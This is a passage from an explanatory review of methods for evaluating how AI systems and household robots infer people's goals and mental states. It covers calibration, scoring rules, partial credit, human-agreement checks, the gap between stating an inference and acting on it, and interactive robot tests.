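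The tester should then remove the true goal from the candidates and run the test again, so that the right answer is "none of these". The tester should record how often the system gives that answer and how often it confidently names a wrong goal. Both runs are necessary because a system that always answered "none of these" would get a perfect score on the second. Bobu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with their 19 goals for a robot arm.

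To check confidence, the tester can collect the cases in which the system is about 80% sure and see whether it is right in about 80% of them. A system without a "none of these" option will tend to fail this check when its candidate goals are poor. If it is 85% sure of its top choice on average but right only 54% of the time, it is overconfident by 31 percentage points, even if it compares its candidates well.

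In Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the average probability given to the true goal, which can reward overconfidence. The Brier score avoids this problem by adding up the squared differences between each goal's probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true goal and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the evidence supports two goals at 60% and 40%, a system that reports those probabilities averages 0.48, while one that gives the first goal 100% averages 0.80.

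*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) reports accuracy after different fractions of the observed actions to show how early a system finds the goal. Recording when the true goal reaches first place and stays there is also useful, because otherwise a system that names a new goal after every action could seem fast because of one lucky guess.

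### Scoring answers at different levels

Free answers are harder to mark because they can be more or less specific than the answer key. For example, the key might be "get an apple" and the robot's answer "make a snack". Patel and Chernova point out that a robot's goals can range from picking up an apple to making breakfast, and recommend a set of goals broad enough to capture what the person intends but specific enough to distinguish variations of that intention.

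One common solution is partial credit. The marking instructions in *CARE-3D* (2026), which concerns questions about 3D scenes, give partial credit to an answer that is more general than the key but captures the main point. However, generous partial credit rewards vagueness, since "do something in the kitchen" is nearly always true. The credit could instead depend on how far an answer narrows down the possibilities:

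credit = log(N / n) / log(N)

N is the number of possible goals and n is the number that fit the answer. If 50 of 1,000 goals are ways of making a snack, "make a snack" scores 0.43 and "get an apple" scores 1. A wrong answer scores 0, as does an answer that fits every goal.

This formula treats "make a snack" as a vaguer version of "get an apple", but making a snack may also be the reason for getting the apple. A robot that infers the reason can offer a pear if there are no apples left. The answer key could therefore list the goal at each level, and the test could include a version of the scene without apples.

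Language models can score answers too highly. *QUEST* (2026), which trained systems to write research reports, at first used a language model to mark each requirement as unmet, partly met or met. About half the scores were close to the maximum, too many to tell good reports from bad ones. Veerabadran and colleagues used a similar scale but checked it against the judgments of people who had watched the videos. When comparing two answers about the same video, a language model with the answer key and the script agreed with a human rater 77% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (75%). A measure of sentence similarity agreed only 60% of the time.

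Another option is to check the inference against what the person does next. The scoring rules in *Vela* (2026) compare predictions about a user with the user's later behaviour, and both the type of behaviour and its object have to match. If someone looks at running shoes and then buys socks, the prediction that they will buy running shoes is scored as wrong. This avoids arguments about wording, but it would mark a correct inference as wrong if the person later changed their mind.

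### When observers disagree

Test designers often remove cases that people disagree about. Veerabadran and colleagues used only 586 of their 3,477 recordings for their comparison with human raters, partly because they required annotators to agree almost perfectly about what each recording showed. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the ambiguous situations that a household robot would face.

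How to treat disagreement among observers depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is of whether a system reasons as people do, the tester should keep the whole spread of answers. When 60% of observers choose tea and 40% choose coffee, a system that gives those probabilities matches them better than one that is certain of tea. The tester should also compare the system's score with how well people match each other, since agreement between people in Block Words was far from perfect.

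If the aim is to help, the correct answer should come from the person being watched. Veerabadran and colleagues knew the goals because they had written the scripts, but outside a laboratory the tester would have to ask the person. Disagreement among observers then shows how ambiguous the behaviour was. If they split evenly between tea and coffee, a robot that saw no more than they did should not be confident either.

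Giving more weight to confident observers may not help much. In a study by You and colleagues, 20 people answered questions about beliefs and rated their confidence. High-confidence answers were right 45% of the time, compared with 25% for low-confidence answers. But people who were more confident overall were not significantly more accurate.

### Stating an inference and using it

A system may correctly answer a question about what someone knows but fail to use that answer when predicting what they will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared these two kinds of question. On a test called SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, which is much worse than guessing between the two options. The model's overall score of 51.5% doesn't show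 this difference. A model might correctly answer that someone doesn't know the milk is sour, then predict that they will pour it away.

Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. So the model could often apply its knowledge when prompted. Saxena and colleagues tested only fairly small models, using only multiple-choice questions, so the gap may differ in stronger models.

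*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent other people's beliefs without using them to choose its actions.

Games test this more directly, because the score depends on what a model does. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. In one version, the model first had to predict the employer's choice, and its own move then followed from that prediction. All three models tested with and without this step earned more with it. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. Without the step, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

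However, Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance, so the higher payoff isn't evidence that it understood its opponent. Groups of players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, which may explain part of the gain. A test should therefore record both the model's inferences and its actions.

Physical coordination seems difficult too. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that process images and text. Most failed to produce nonverbal signals that pointed consistently in the right direction, and their partners failed to act on the signals they did receive. In the *MindPower* (2025) test, a robot must infer what a person has in mind, decide what to do and write out a sequence of actions.

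### Testing robots that act without being asked

A robot's actions also change what the person does next, which a recording can't show. Patel and Chernova demonstrated this with two earlier systems that predict where someone will move household objects. They first compared each system's actions with a fixed record of a user's behaviour, then let the systems act in a simulated home. One simulated user followed a script and worked around the robot. The other used a language model to decide whether to accept each of the robot's actions, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when the robot acts wrongly or misses chances to help.

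| System | Fixed record | Scripted user | User who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

A misplaced bowl has no consequences in the fixed record, but in the simulated home the user has to find it or put it back. The robot then faces a situation unlike those it learned from, so it makes more mistakes.

Patel and Chernova recommend comparing what the user does with what they would have done without the robot. One measure is net actions saved, the number of actions the robot made unnecessary minus the number the user took to undo its work. The other is perturbed actions, which the user still had to take, but with an object the robot had misplaced. Suppose someone would have taken 100 actions alone. If the robot makes 30 of them unnecessary, the user takes 10 actions to undo its work, and 8 of the remaining actions involve a misplaced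 object, the robot has saved a net 20% of the actions and perturbed 8%.

Either figure can mislead on its own. With the adapting user, STREAK perturbed only 11% of actions, the lowest figure except for a robot that knew the future. But its net saving was −160%, meaning it added 1.6 actions for each one the user would have taken alone.

These measures count every action as equally tiring, and the simulated users kept nearly the same goals throughout. A real person who no longer has to set the table might start on something else, which could be the biggest benefit of the robot. Measuring that would require studying people who live with a robot for weeks or months.
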